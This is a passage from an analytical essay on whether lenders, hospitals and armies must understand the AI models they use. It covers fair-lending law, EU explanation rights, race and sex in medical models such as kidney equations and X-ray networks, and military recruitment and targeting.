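One objection to step 5 is that a lender does enough by comparing approval rates between groups. The new rule weakens this objection because such comparisons now carry much less legal weight. The lender in the example approved 80% of group A and 20% of group B because of where they lived. Until July 2026, an applicant from group B could have begun a case with this 60-point gap, and the lender would have had to defend its use of postcode as a business necessity. Under the new rule, the gap alone no longer violates the Act. The applicant has to prove disparate treatment, so evidence of what the model relied on becomes more valuable to her.

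The strength of such evidence depends on whether the model relies on a protected trait directly or through a proxy. If the lender gave its model the applicants' sex, and the prediction changed when an investigator altered that entry, she would have strong evidence of disparate treatment. If the model relied on a proxy such as postcode, the same test would establish only that it uses postcode. The investigator would also have to show that postcode was standing in for race, which may be impossible to learn from the model alone, as in the example of the two towns. She would then have to show that somebody intended postcode to serve that purpose. Training produces proxies without anybody intending them, so in the typical case discussed here, even a complete understanding of the model would not establish a violation.

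The rule may also discourage lenders from checking their models for proxies. A lender that never checks can truthfully say that it did not intend to use one. If it checks, finds that postcode stands in for race and keeps the model, it has created evidence that a claimant could use against it. Even then, the claimant might lose. In a 1979 case about job preferences for veterans, the Supreme Court held that a discriminatory purpose under the Constitution means acting because of the effect on a group, not merely in spite of it. If courts read the CFPB's rule the same way, a lender could keep a known proxy because it predicts repayment.

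An approval gap may still be some evidence of intentional discrimination. One industry commenter acknowledged that parts of a disparate-impact case could help prove disparate treatment. Others asked the CFPB to declare that a statistical gap is never enough on its own, but the CFPB declined and left the question to the courts. It also declined to confirm that lenders may keep estimating applicants' race, for instance from names and addresses, to check their own compliance.

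That second refusal matters because lenders need such estimates to look for proxies. Regulation B lets lenders use otherwise forbidden information to test themselves, but it prohibits using any protected characteristic except age as a variable in the kind of statistical scoring system it recognises. This could rule out Grabowicz and colleagues' remedy of including race during training and then removing its influence. A lender might argue that race is no longer a variable in the finished model, but would be taking a legal risk to make its model fairer.

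Regulators will also have less evidence about business loans. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, a separate rule of 1 May 2026 removed prices and reasons for denial from the data that lenders must report on small business credit.

### Court challenges, housing law and the states

Two lawsuits seek to overturn the rule on disparate impact. The National Fair Housing Alliance, which warns of the risk from lenders' algorithms without protection against disparate impact, sued in Washington with three other organisations on 27 May 2026. According to the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor, the plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, so lenders have been subject to it since July. Both sides are due to file written arguments until 12 January 2027. The blog says the loser will probably appeal and the Supreme Court may well agree with the CFPB.

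The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development corporations filed the other case in Massachusetts on 29 October 2026, as Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. Two federal courts could therefore reach different conclusions about the same rule.

The rule would matter less to Lucie if she had applied for a mortgage, since she could still use the Fair Housing Act. As NCLC points out, that Act also covers home equity and home improvement loans. Since 2013, regulations from the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) have set out how a disparate impact claim under the Act works, including who must prove what. But in January 2026 HUD proposed to repeal them and leave the standards to the courts, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *HUD Proposes to Rescind Fair Housing Act Disparate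 Impact Regulations* (2026). Georgetown Law's *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* argues that repeal would leave the protection in place but could make it harder to enforce by making litigation more complex.

For her personal loan, Lucie would have to rely on state law. According to NCLC, every state except Mississippi has a credit discrimination statute, though not all of them allow disparate-impact claims. NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York as states with strong laws. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that a credit decision with a disparate impact may be unlawful there, and Maryland added protection against discriminatory effects to its fair housing law in May 2026.

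Colorado has gone further by legislating specifically on automated decisions, but the duties in its statute, SB 26-189, begin on 1 January 2027. They would not apply to a refusal in December 2026.

Federal supervision has also become lighter. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a law firm's summary, reports that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, has deferred its upcoming fair-lending examinations. A bank that makes mortgages or lends in several states still has good reason to measure approval gaps. One commenter told the CFPB that the rule was unlikely to change banks' compliance programmes much, because states and private plaintiffs could still sue them.

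### What Lucie could ask for in Europe

In the European Union, Lucie's main rights come from data protection and consumer credit law. For certain automated decisions, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the decision's significance and likely consequences for them. Scholars disagreed for years about whether this was a right to an explanation or only a limited right to be informed. Górski (2026) notes in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* that the GDPR explicitly mentions an explanation only in its preamble.

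The GDPR's rules on automated decisions concern those based "solely" on automated processing. Often one company computes a credit score and another decides whether to lend. The scoring company could say it had decided nothing, and the lender could say it did not know how the score was calculated. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union closed most of this gap in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract.

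In February 2025, the Court considered what the explanation must contain. The case concerned the Austrian customer whom a mobile phone operator had refused a contract costing €10 a month. An Austrian court had already found that Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which assessed his credit, had given him too little information, and another court needed to know what the company now had to do.

According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, the company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the customer can understand which of his data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm would not be enough, because it would be neither concise nor intelligible. The Court suggested, but did not require, telling the customer to what extent different data would have changed the result, which is the idea behind a counterfactual explanation.

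Lucie could therefore expect more than the American list. Her bank might have to tell her that it used her income, repayment record, time at her address and postcode, and that she would have got the loan with a clean repayment record. If it told her that a different postcode would have changed the result, she would have a reason to investigate possible discrimination. In Europe, a pattern of refusals by postcode can still amount to indirect discrimination without proof of intention, so the bank might have to justify using postcodes.

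But the bank can choose which variation to describe. If several changes would have reversed the refusal, it could mention the applicant's repayment record and leave out her postcode. The judgment requires the company to describe how it used the customer's data, which may limit this choice, but it does not specify how detailed the description must be.

The words "actually applied" exclude a plausible explanation that does not match the model. A bank that cannot find out how its network used Lucie's postcode cannot be sure that it has described the principles actually applied, even if it sincerely tries. European law therefore supports step 5 more strongly than the American notice does, at least for the data the bank fed into the model. It is less clear that the bank must look for a learned feature that stands in for race, because it never gave the model her race.

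### Trade secrets

Companies often object that an explanation would reveal their trade secrets. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the Court held that a company must then give the supposedly protected information to a court or supervisory authority, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the applicant may see. A country cannot pass a law that denies access as a rule when a trade secret is at stake.

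This procedure deals with secrecy but not with opacity. If nobody can follow the formula, the judge who gets confidential access to its 150,000 connections will understand it no better than the company does.

Before this judgment, national courts often required less. Górski describes decisions that let companies withhold their source code and exact parameters if they disclosed information such as the categories of data and the main factors that influenced outcomes. In 2023 a court of appeal in Amsterdam required disclosure of only the general weights that a system gave to its factors across all cases. Lucie could learn from those weights, for example, that income usually counts for half of the score, but not that a few late payments decided her case. Such an answer is hard to defend after the 2025 judgment, which concerns how the company used the data of the person asking.

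### The consumer credit directive

Since 20 November 2026, a more specific rule has applied to consumer loans. Article 18(8) of the EU's 2023 directive on consumer credit gives an applicant the right to a clear and comprehensible explanation of how the lender assessed her creditworthiness. The explanation must cover the logic and risks of the automated processing, and its significance and effects on the decision. She can also give her own view and ask the lender to review the decision. A directive works through national law, so Lucie would rely on the statute that implements it in her country.

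The directive applies whenever the assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data. If a loan officer at Lucie's bank looks at the score, reads her file and then refuses her, the bank could argue under the GDPR about how strongly the officer drew on the score. The directive would still require the bank to give her the explanation.

The directive also restricts what the lender may consider. The lender must base its assessment on relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances, and that information must be necessary and proportionate. The accounts Lucie follows on Twitter do not seem to qualify. If an explanation revealed that the lender had used them, she would have grounds to object even if they predicted repayment well and were unrelated to any protected attribute.

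How much detail the new right requires is still uncertain. Górski notes that an account of the "logic" could be anything from a statement that the bank used an AI system to all the formulas that turned Lucie's data into a score. In the SCHUFA case, the Advocate General, who advises the Court, thought people should learn both the general weight of each factor and the reasons for their own result. That is a sensible reading of the directive too, since its text mentions the effects on "the decision".

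### The AI Act's right to an explanation

The EU's AI Act has its own right to an explanation, in Article 86. It covers decisions based on the output of high-risk AI systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

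However, Article 86 applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide the right. Górski concludes that it does not apply to credit scoring, because Article 18(8) of the consumer credit directive applies instead. This is probably correct for Lucie's personal loan, but it may be too broad for credit in general, because the directive does not cover mortgages. An applicant refused a mortgage might still need Article 86 for any explanation the GDPR did not entitle her to, particularly if a human had made the final decision.

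An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems of this kind until 2 December 2027. The postponement appears to cover Chapter III of the Act, which contains those duties. Article 86 is in a later chapter, on enforcement and remedies, so on a literal reading it was not postponed and has applied since the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026. But it protects only people affected by a high-risk system, and the provision that makes credit scoring high-risk is in Chapter III. A lender could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until December 2027, so nobody can use the right before then. This reading fits the purpose of the delay, and an applicant would be unwise to depend on Article 86 before that date.

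Lucie loses little by this, since she can already use the consumer credit directive and the GDPR.

### Explanation or justification?

Górski, who works on law and computing at the University of Warsaw, thinks lenders could satisfy these rules on paper while telling applicants nothing useful, which he calls a "regulatory fiction". He argues that technical explanations arose to help developers improve models, but consumers need knowledge they can act on. They don't get it from the raw output of an explanation method, or from merely being told that an AI system took part.

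If Lucie's bank told her that time at address contributed 40% towards her refusal, she would not know whether that figure was unusual, why the bank considered time at address relevant, or whether it was entitled to use it. In Górski's earlier research, lawyers who saw passages of text that an AI system had marked as important were unsure what to make of them. This is only indirect evidence about applicants like Lucie, because the lawyers were not reading about their own finances. But someone with no legal or technical training would probably not find a list of percentages easier to use.

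Górski's remedy is to require lenders to justify their decisions. He borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, which is how someone reached a conclusion, and the context of justification, which is how they defend it. People expect a judge to state the facts and the relevant law, and to argue from them to the verdict. A judge who relies on an expert witness cannot simply write that the expert has decided the matter, and Górski thinks a bank should not be able to defer to a credit score in the same way. It should set out the facts of the case and the applicable legal and contractual rules, and argue from them to its decision. European guidance on automated decisions similarly calls for companies to explain why they consider the categories of data they use to be relevant.

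This would help Lucie dispute the refusal. If the bank had to defend its use of time at address, she could reply that she moved for a better-paid job. In the American notice, by contrast, the bank can write "length of residence" without further explanation.

But a justification in Górski's sense need not describe what produced the decision. The bank could write a persuasive letter about Lucie's late payments when the deciding factor was her postcode. A loan officer who did this deliberately would be lying, but with an opaque model the officer might believe the letter, because nobody at the bank knew about the postcode. Górski suggests that language models could in principle draft justifications, but recognises that these may be only "seemingly" convincing, which would make the problem worse. A letter that left out the postcode would also fail the tests in existing law, because the American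 commentary requires the factors that the lender actually scored and the Court of Justice requires the principles actually applied.

So a justification can only supplement a faithful account of what the model relied on. The comparison with judges holds up better if the law binds lenders to the reasons they give. An appeal court can check whether a judge's stated reasons support the verdict and whether the judge applied the same rule to other people, so it does not need to know what went on in the judge's mind. A regulator could check Lucie's bank in the same way. If late payments justified refusing her, the bank should also have refused applicants from the other postcode with the same income and late payments, and its records would show whether it did.

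## When may a medical model use race, sex or age?

Sex and age affect how bodies work, how common many diseases are and what a test result means, so it may be acceptable for a medical model to rely on them. A doctor who ignored a patient's sex when reading a blood test, for example, could miss a failing kidney. This makes Premise 4 of the argument, that reliance on a protected attribute is impermissible in some decisions, harder to apply in medicine than in lending, where charging women more because of their sex would usually be illegal. A hospital needs to know both whether its model relies on a protected attribute and whether that reliance is justified.

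### Sex, age and race in one equation

Until 2021 the standard American equation for kidney function used sex, age and race. It starts from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that healthy kidneys remove from the blood. A high level usually means weak kidneys, but muscular people produce more creatinine to begin with. The equation estimates how much blood the kidneys filter, in millilitres per minute, adjusted for body size. For a man with more than 0.9 milligrams of creatinine per decilitre of blood, the version from 2009 was

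filtration rate = 141 × (creatinine / 0.9)^−1.209 × 0.993^age × 1.159 (if Black)

and its replacement in 2021 was

filtration rate = 142 × (creatinine / 0.9)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age

The versions for women divide creatinine by 0.7 instead of 0.9 and add a small multiplier. For patients aged 50 with a creatinine level of 3.7, the equations give these results:

| | 2009 equation | 2021 equation |
|---|---|---|
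| Black man | 20.8 | 19.1 |
| Other man | 18.0 | 19.1 |
| Black woman | 15.6 | 14.3 |
| Other woman | 13.5 | 14.3 |

In the United States, patients can start accumulating waiting time for a kidney transplant once their rate falls to 20. Under the old equation, the Black man in the table could not have started until his kidneys got worse, while a non-Black man of the same age with the same blood test result would already have qualified.

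Sex is easy to justify as an input when estimating kidney function from creatinine. Women have less muscle on average, so the same creatinine level is a sign of weaker kidneys in a woman than in a man. Race was included because studies found that Black participants' kidneys filtered more blood, on average, than those of other participants with the same creatinine level. Many people attributed this to greater muscle mass, but the evidence was weak, and a patient's recorded race is a poor guide to that patient's muscle mass.

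In 2021 a task force of two American kidney organisations recommended the equation without race. Lesley Inker and colleagues, who developed it, had compared both versions with direct measurements of the filtration rate. The old equation overestimated the rate by a median of 3.7 in Black participants and 0.5 in others. The new one underestimated it by 3.6 in Black participants and overestimated it by 3.9 in others, so removing race widened the difference in errors between the groups.

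The case for removing race from estimates of kidney function depends partly on how errors affect patients. Overestimating kidney function can delay a transplant, while underestimating it can bring treatment forward but may also lead doctors to prescribe too little of a drug. Inker and colleagues found that adding a second blood test, for a protein called cystatin C that depends less on muscle, made the estimates more accurate and reduced the difference between groups without using race. If an attribute only stands in for something doctors can measure, they should usually measure that instead.

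Doctors could have this debate because the number 1.159 was printed in the equation, but a model that reads X-rays has no such number for them to find and delete.

### Race in X-rays

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images alone. Their main data were three collections of chest X-rays from about 209,000 patients. They measured success by AUC, which here is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen Black patient than to a randomly chosen patient of another race. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

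The networks scored 0.98 or 0.99 on new patients from the collection they had trained on, and at least 0.95 on the other collections. Other networks scored between 0.87 and 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms. Radiologists widely believe that identifying race from such images is almost impossible, although Gichoya and colleagues do not report testing radiologists on this.

The researchers then looked for what the networks were using to predict race. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and a list of each patient's diseases gave at most 0.61. Even a model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached only 0.65. Dimming the brightest parts of the X-rays, to hide differences in bone density, barely affected the networks' performance. In most cases, the networks predicted race nearly as well from one ninth of the image as from the whole. After one kind of filtering, the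 radiologists on the team could not tell that the images were X-rays, yet networks trained on them still predicted race well.

The team had full access to the networks and knew what the networks were predicting, but could not isolate the features responsible. This strongly supports premise 2, that models may learn features people cannot understand.

Other studies have found weaker signals. Gichoya and colleagues cite one with 1,296 patients in which the AUC for race was only 0.66, and suggest that its training method may have reduced performance. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* tested models on ultrasound videos of the heart. The models predicted age and sex accurately at more than one institution, but their race predictions were less accurate and did not generalize reliably to other institutions. The researchers concluded that the models were inferring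 race from known differences between the patient groups. Race may therefore be harder to detect in some kinds of medical image than in chest X-rays.

In their published study, Gichoya and colleagues trained networks to detect race in medical images. The results show that the images contain this information, but even perfect detection would not show that a model for diagnosing disease uses it. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, includes a more relevant test. The team trained a network only to detect disease, froze everything except its final layer, and trained a new final layer to predict race. This gave AUCs of 0.80 for Asian patients, 0.84 for White patients and 0.86 for Black patients. The disease model therefore encoded race, but the test did not establish that its diagnoses relied on it.

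Gichoya and colleagues acknowledge that they did not establish any new racial disparities in performance. But they also write that models appear to use their ability to recognise race to produce different health outcomes, a claim that goes beyond what their experiments show.

### Error gaps and new hospitals

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, studied the link between encoding and unequal errors. They trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from a Boston hospital, covering four diagnostic tasks, four patient groupings (age, race, sex, and sex and race together) and six training methods. They ran each combination with 12 settings and three random starts per setting.

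They measured how strongly each model encoded the patient's group, and how often it missed disease in each group. In ordinary models, the gap between age groups was as large as 30 percentage points. Models that encoded an attribute more strongly tended to have larger gaps. The correlation was 0.82 for age when recognising X-rays with no disease, 0.71 for race when detecting fluid around the lungs, and 0.59 for sex when detecting a collapsed lung.

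These correlations suggest that some of the models were using demographic information as a shortcut, which is how Yang and colleagues interpret them. But the evidence is indirect. A group might have more missed diagnoses because its disease is harder to see on an X-ray, and a model's encoding could vary with this difficulty.

Several training methods reduced the gaps. In an ordinary model for detecting an enlarged heart, the rate of missed diagnoses differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. Two methods closed this gap with little loss of overall accuracy. One gave more weight to the group on which the model did worst, and the other penalised the model for encoding which group a patient belonged to.

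In recognising healthy X-rays, however, models with smaller gaps in error rates between groups tended to have larger gaps in calibration, meaning that their stated probabilities were more accurate for some groups than for others. An example shows why equal error rates and equal calibration conflict. Suppose a model detects 80% of enlarged hearts and wrongly flags 10% of healthy ones, whatever the patient's age. If 400 of 1,000 older patients have the condition, the model flags 320 of them and 60 healthy people, so 84% of its warnings are right. If only 50 of 1,000 younger patients have it, the model flags 40 of them and 95 healthy people, so only 30% of its warnings are right. A doctor who ignored age would misinterpret the warning for one group or the other.

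Corrections made at one hospital also often failed to carry over to others. Yang and colleagues tested their models on X-rays from five other collections, in the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Models that were more accurate in Boston were generally more accurate elsewhere too, but fairness was less predictable. In 5 of 16 combinations of task and attribute, models with smaller fairness gaps in Boston tended to have larger ones elsewhere, and in 3 more the relationship was only weakly positive.

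In another test, a model trained at Stanford misclassified ill men and ill women as healthy at almost the same rate. On the Boston X-rays, that rate rose by 0.8 percentage points for men and 3.9 for women. The resulting gap of 3.2 points means the model would miss about 32 more cases per 1,000 ill women than per 1,000 ill men.

A hospital buying a model may be unable to measure such gaps before using it on its own patients. Yang and colleagues therefore compared ways for a developer to choose models using data from only the original hospital. Choosing the models that encoded the least demographic information led to smaller gaps at other hospitals, on average, than choosing those with the smallest gaps at the original one. So measuring what a model encodes can help predict gaps at other hospitals that testing its outcomes at the original hospital would miss.

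The best medical model may use a patient's sex, because sex can be a direct cause of disease, as Yang and colleagues note in the case of breast cancer. The model's reliance on sex should then match its true effect on the disease. Race is usually not a direct cause, but it may be associated with a disease through poverty, which can vary between places and over time. A model that learned the association in one city could therefore be wrong in another.

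In 2025 Yang and other colleagues reported that CheXzero, a model trained on X-rays and their written reports, missed disease more often in disadvantaged groups, especially in Black women. In December 2025 Kun-Hsing Yu of Harvard Medical School and colleagues found that models for diagnosing cancer from microscope images of tissue performed unequally by race, sex or age in about 29% of diagnostic tasks. A training method that emphasized differences between cancers over differences between patient groups removed about 88% of the disparities.

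In pathology, it is especially hard to decide whether a model's use of race is justified. Some tumour mutations are more common in some groups than in others, so a model could pick up real biology that also reveals a patient's race. If the mutation determines the right treatment, removing all information about race could also remove useful information about the tumour. But if the mutation only correlates with the diagnosis, the model may give wrong results for patients whose tumours do not fit the pattern for their group.

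### Cost in place of need

The best-known case of racial bias in an American health algorithm did not involve a hidden feature of this kind. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial program that selected patients with complex needs for extra care, such as appointments with dedicated nurses. The program did not receive patients' race, but at any given risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients.

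The researchers had records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients for the extra care if their scores were in the top 3%. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8.

Obermeyer and colleagues could trace the cause because they could see the program's inputs, predictions and training objective. The developer had trained it to predict each patient's medical costs, assuming that people who need more care cost more. But care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Possible reasons include difficulty getting to appointments, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. The score predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, care cost $5,147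 the following year for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients.

Adding race to the inputs would not have solved this, since the program already predicted what it was built to predict. An explanation of an individual score might also have looked harmless, because it could truthfully have listed past costs, diagnoses and medicines, which all seem relevant to a patient's health. To find the fault, someone had to compare what the program was predicting with what the hospital wanted to know.

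The researchers trained new models that differed only in their target. When the target was total cost, 14.1% of the patients in the highest-risk group were Black. The share was 21.0% for avoidable costs, such as emergency visits, and 26.7% for chronic conditions that flared up during the year. A more widely quoted result, that removing the bias would raise the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a simulation rather than a retrained model. The simulation replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally sick.

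Doctors made many of the final enrolment decisions but corrected only a little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who entered the programme, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores. Human review is a weak safeguard when reviewers do not know that the score measures the wrong thing.

This case supports a duty to understand a model's purpose and training data more than a duty to understand its learned features. It also weakens the view that only opaque models are dangerous, because a hospital could have made the same mistake with a simple scorecard that predicted cost.

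### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

Some philosophers doubt that doctors need to understand a model at all. In 2019 Alex John London argued that medicine has always used treatments that nobody could explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still do not know exactly why lithium stabilises mood. His argument runs:

1. Medical theories about diseases and treatments are often incomplete or wrong.
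2. Careful tests can establish that a treatment works even when nobody knows why.
3. Patients can suffer when doctors trust a plausible explanation more than such tests.
4. Researchers can test a diagnostic model carefully too.
5. Therefore, doctors should not reject a more accurate model merely because it is opaque.

The history of breast cancer surgery supports premise 3. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much tissue as possible because they believed this would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that they were wrong, but by then many women had had more drastic surgery than they needed. London thinks preferring simpler models without evidence of an offsetting benefit could also cause deaths.

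He would restrict each model to tasks for which researchers have tested it on data from varied settings, and compare it with existing care in trials that measure patient outcomes. Hospitals would then keep auditing it. He would not trust a model just because its developer reports a high score. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* uses the term "Validation View" for the position that sufficiently accurate and reliable tools may not need explaining, and contrasts it with the "Explanation View".

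The other side often cites a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia. It ranked patients with asthma as less likely to die than others, which was true in the data because hospitals usually sent asthma patients straight to intensive care. Rich Caruana and colleagues concluded that a less accurate model that doctors could read and correct would be safer. London replies that the network was right about who would die under normal care, and that it would be wrong only if doctors used it to decide who needed that care, which is a different task.

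London is right about the source of the mistake, which resembles confusing cost with need, but someone still has to notice the mistake. In the pneumonia project, researchers noticed it because a second, readable model had learned the same rule about asthma. A trial might also have revealed it, though perhaps only after doctors had sent some asthma patients home.

The argument weakens when a model's accuracy differs between groups. Suppose doctors reading scans detect 90% of cases of a disease in every group. A model detects 95% of cases in White patients, who make up nine tenths of those with the disease, and 70% in Black patients, who make up the rest. Overall it detects 92.5%, so a trial that reported only the average would favour replacing the doctors with the model, even though Black patients would be much worse off. A hospital could use the model for White patients and doctors for Black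 patients, but it would then be using race to decide who reads a scan. It could avoid this by using both the model and doctors for every patient, but that would cost more.

London could accept all of this and require separate results for each group, as a careful drug trial might. Differences between hospitals are harder for him, because a pill contains the same compound everywhere, while a model's accuracy can depend on the scanner, the staff's procedures and the mix of patients. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a systematic review, found that models lost up to 24% of their specificity, the share of healthy people they correctly clear, when researchers tested them on outside data. In most of these tests, the models still detected more than 85% of people with the disease.

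A hospital can respond by testing the model on its own patients, which is consistent with London's view. But a small hospital may see too few patients from some groups to do this reliably. If only a few dozen patients in one group had the disease, the hospital would need a long time to detect a difference of three percentage points in missed diagnoses. Yang and colleagues' finding about encoding matters most in such cases, because developers can look for demographic information inside a model before any new hospital uses it. This inspection still falls well short of explaining how the model reaches a diagnosis.

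Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, defend interpretability on more practical grounds. Clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate one that they cannot interpret, and Hatherley and colleagues think designers have a reason to respect this preference. An accurate model does patients little good if their doctors ignore it. But the preference could be a mistake that training or experience would correct, so it does not show which model is better for patients.

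London's comparison with drugs fits diagnosis better than decisions about who gets scarce care, because researchers can later check whether a patient had a collapsed lung but cannot test who deserved the last bed in intensive care. *"Just" accuracy?* argues that fair procedures for allocating medical resources require explanations as well as accuracy. The same problem arises when doctors want to withdraw treatment they believe is futile. According to *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, disputes often arise because families do not know whether doctors are withdrawing treatment because it would fail or because the hospital is rationing it. Telling families that the model is usually right would not tell them which reason applies.

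### What American health law requires

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act of 2010 bans discrimination based on race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 rule, 45 CFR 92.210, applies the ban to "patient care decision support tools", which include trained models and simple equations. Since 1 May 2025, hospitals and other covered organisations have had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure a protected attribute, and then to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them.

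The rule allows some uses of protected attributes, so a hospital can keep age and sex in the kidney equation if it has good clinical reasons. The duty to look for risky tools is easy to apply to the equation's old race term, which anyone could see, but hard to apply to an X-ray model, which takes only pixels and has no input for race. The general ban on discrimination still applies to the use of such a model, but a hospital could argue that it had no specific duty to search the model's learned features.

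Protection against unintended discrimination has also weakened. In 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a final rule that ended its use of disparate impact under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bans racial discrimination by organisations that receive federal money. KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026), a brief from a health policy research organisation, examines how this could affect racial disparities in health. The change matters for tools like the cost algorithm. It excluded race and its developer had an ordinary business reason for predicting cost, so a claim against it would depend heavily on its effects.

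The change to Title VI does not repeal Section 1557, which is a separate statute. But Section 1557 takes its ban on racial discrimination from Title VI, so a hospital could argue that unequal effects alone no longer violate either law. Evidence of what a model relied on would then matter more, as with consumer credit, although the unintended use of a proxy may still be lawful.

Since January 2025, federal rules have required developers of certified electronic health records to give users information about the predictive models they supply, including whether race, sex or date of birth is an input, how the developer checked for fairness, and how the model performed in outside tests. In December 2025, HHS proposed removing these disclosures as part of a broader reduction in certification requirements.

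The final version, HHS's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), was due for publication on 28 October, with most changes taking effect 60 days later and some on 1 January 2027. The older requirements formally remain in place in early December 2026. *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (Landi, 2026) reports that the department kept most of the proposal's core aims but scaled the proposal back significantly. The final rule covers decision support, so the present disclosures to hospitals may not continue unchanged.

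The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. Federal law exempts some decision support software if, among other conditions, a health professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations. This gives developers a legal incentive to make such software understandable. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images, so the FDA still regulates an X-ray model even if its developer can fully explain it.

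For devices, the FDA's approach is closer to London's. In January 2025 it published draft guidance recommending that developers assess performance in relevant groups, including by race, sex and age, but guidance does not bind developers. Yang and colleagues noted in 2024 that the FDA did not require validation of clinical models on outside data and relied on the developer's own assessment. Their experiments suggest this is a serious weakness, because a developer could honestly report equal error rates across groups for a model whose error rates are unequal at another hospital.

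### The European timetable

Medical software in the European Union already needs clinical evidence under the Medical Device Regulation. The AI Act adds duties for devices that need assessment by an outside body, including checks for bias in training data, technical documentation and human oversight. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act, postponed these duties until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

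Even then, the Act's right to an explanation will not help most patients, because Article 86 covers a separate list of high-risk uses that includes the triage of emergency patients but not diagnostic devices in general. A patient made to wait for an ambulance might be able to ask what part a model played in that decision, but a patient whose cancer a model missed on an X-ray would not have this right.

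## What must be understood about a model used in defence?

An army decides whom to recruit, promote and trust with secrets, much as a civilian employer does. It also decides whom and what to attack, under the law of armed conflict. A model may influence all these decisions, but the need to understand it differs between them. A rejected recruit can ask for reasons, while someone whom a model mistakes for an enemy fighter may never learn that a model was involved.

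### Recruitment, promotion and security vetting

Suppose an army trains a model on the careers of past officers to predict which lieutenants will do well. The US military opened its last combat jobs to women only in 2016, so older records of infantry command belong almost entirely to men. The model might learn to score officers higher for years in the infantry, which may be a sign of leadership but is also a proxy for sex. Tessa McDermid, writing for the NATO Association of Canada, warns of the possibility that recruiting algorithms will pass over women because few women have served.

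Security vetting is a harder case. Vetting officers often ask about relatives abroad, because a foreign government could put pressure on them. A model that counts foreign relatives uses a relevant fact but also penalises immigrants and their children. To find out whether the penalty exceeds the real risk, the agency would have to compare outcomes by group, as a lender would with postcodes. But so few people with access to secrets betray them that there are hardly any betrayals to compare. The model may have to learn from earlier vetting officers' decisions instead, and so learn their prejudices too.

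People can sometimes get reasons for these decisions. In the United States, a 1995 executive order required agencies to give anyone refused access to classified information a written explanation, as detailed as national security allowed. However, the Supreme Court had held in 1988 that the board that hears dismissed federal employees' appeals could not review the merits of a refusal. In Europe, a 2000 directive on equal treatment in employment allows member states to exempt their armed forces from its rules on age and disability. Sex discrimination is harder to excuse, and in the same year the Court of Justice ruled against Germany's exclusion of women from almost all military posts involving weapons.

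The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, does not apply to AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Legislators reasoned that national security is each member state's responsibility and that international law is a better framework for regulating lethal force. Because the exclusion covers only exclusive use, recruitment software that a company sells to both armies and supermarkets must still meet the Act's requirements for hiring systems once those requirements begin to apply. Targeting software and a vetting model that a defence ministry builds for itself would probably both fall outside the Act.

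### Distinction and precautions

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, requires armies to distinguish people they may attack from people they may not. *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, a 2025 report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), sets out the main rules. Under the principle of distinction, parties to a conflict may attack only combatants and military objectives, not civilians. They must also spare medics and wounded or surrendering fighters.

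In a war between states, combatants are mostly members of the armed forces. In a civil war, fighters have no formal combatant status and may wear no uniform, so a decision to attack depends on what a person does, such as taking a direct part in the fighting. ("Combatant" below covers anyone whom the law permits an army to attack.)

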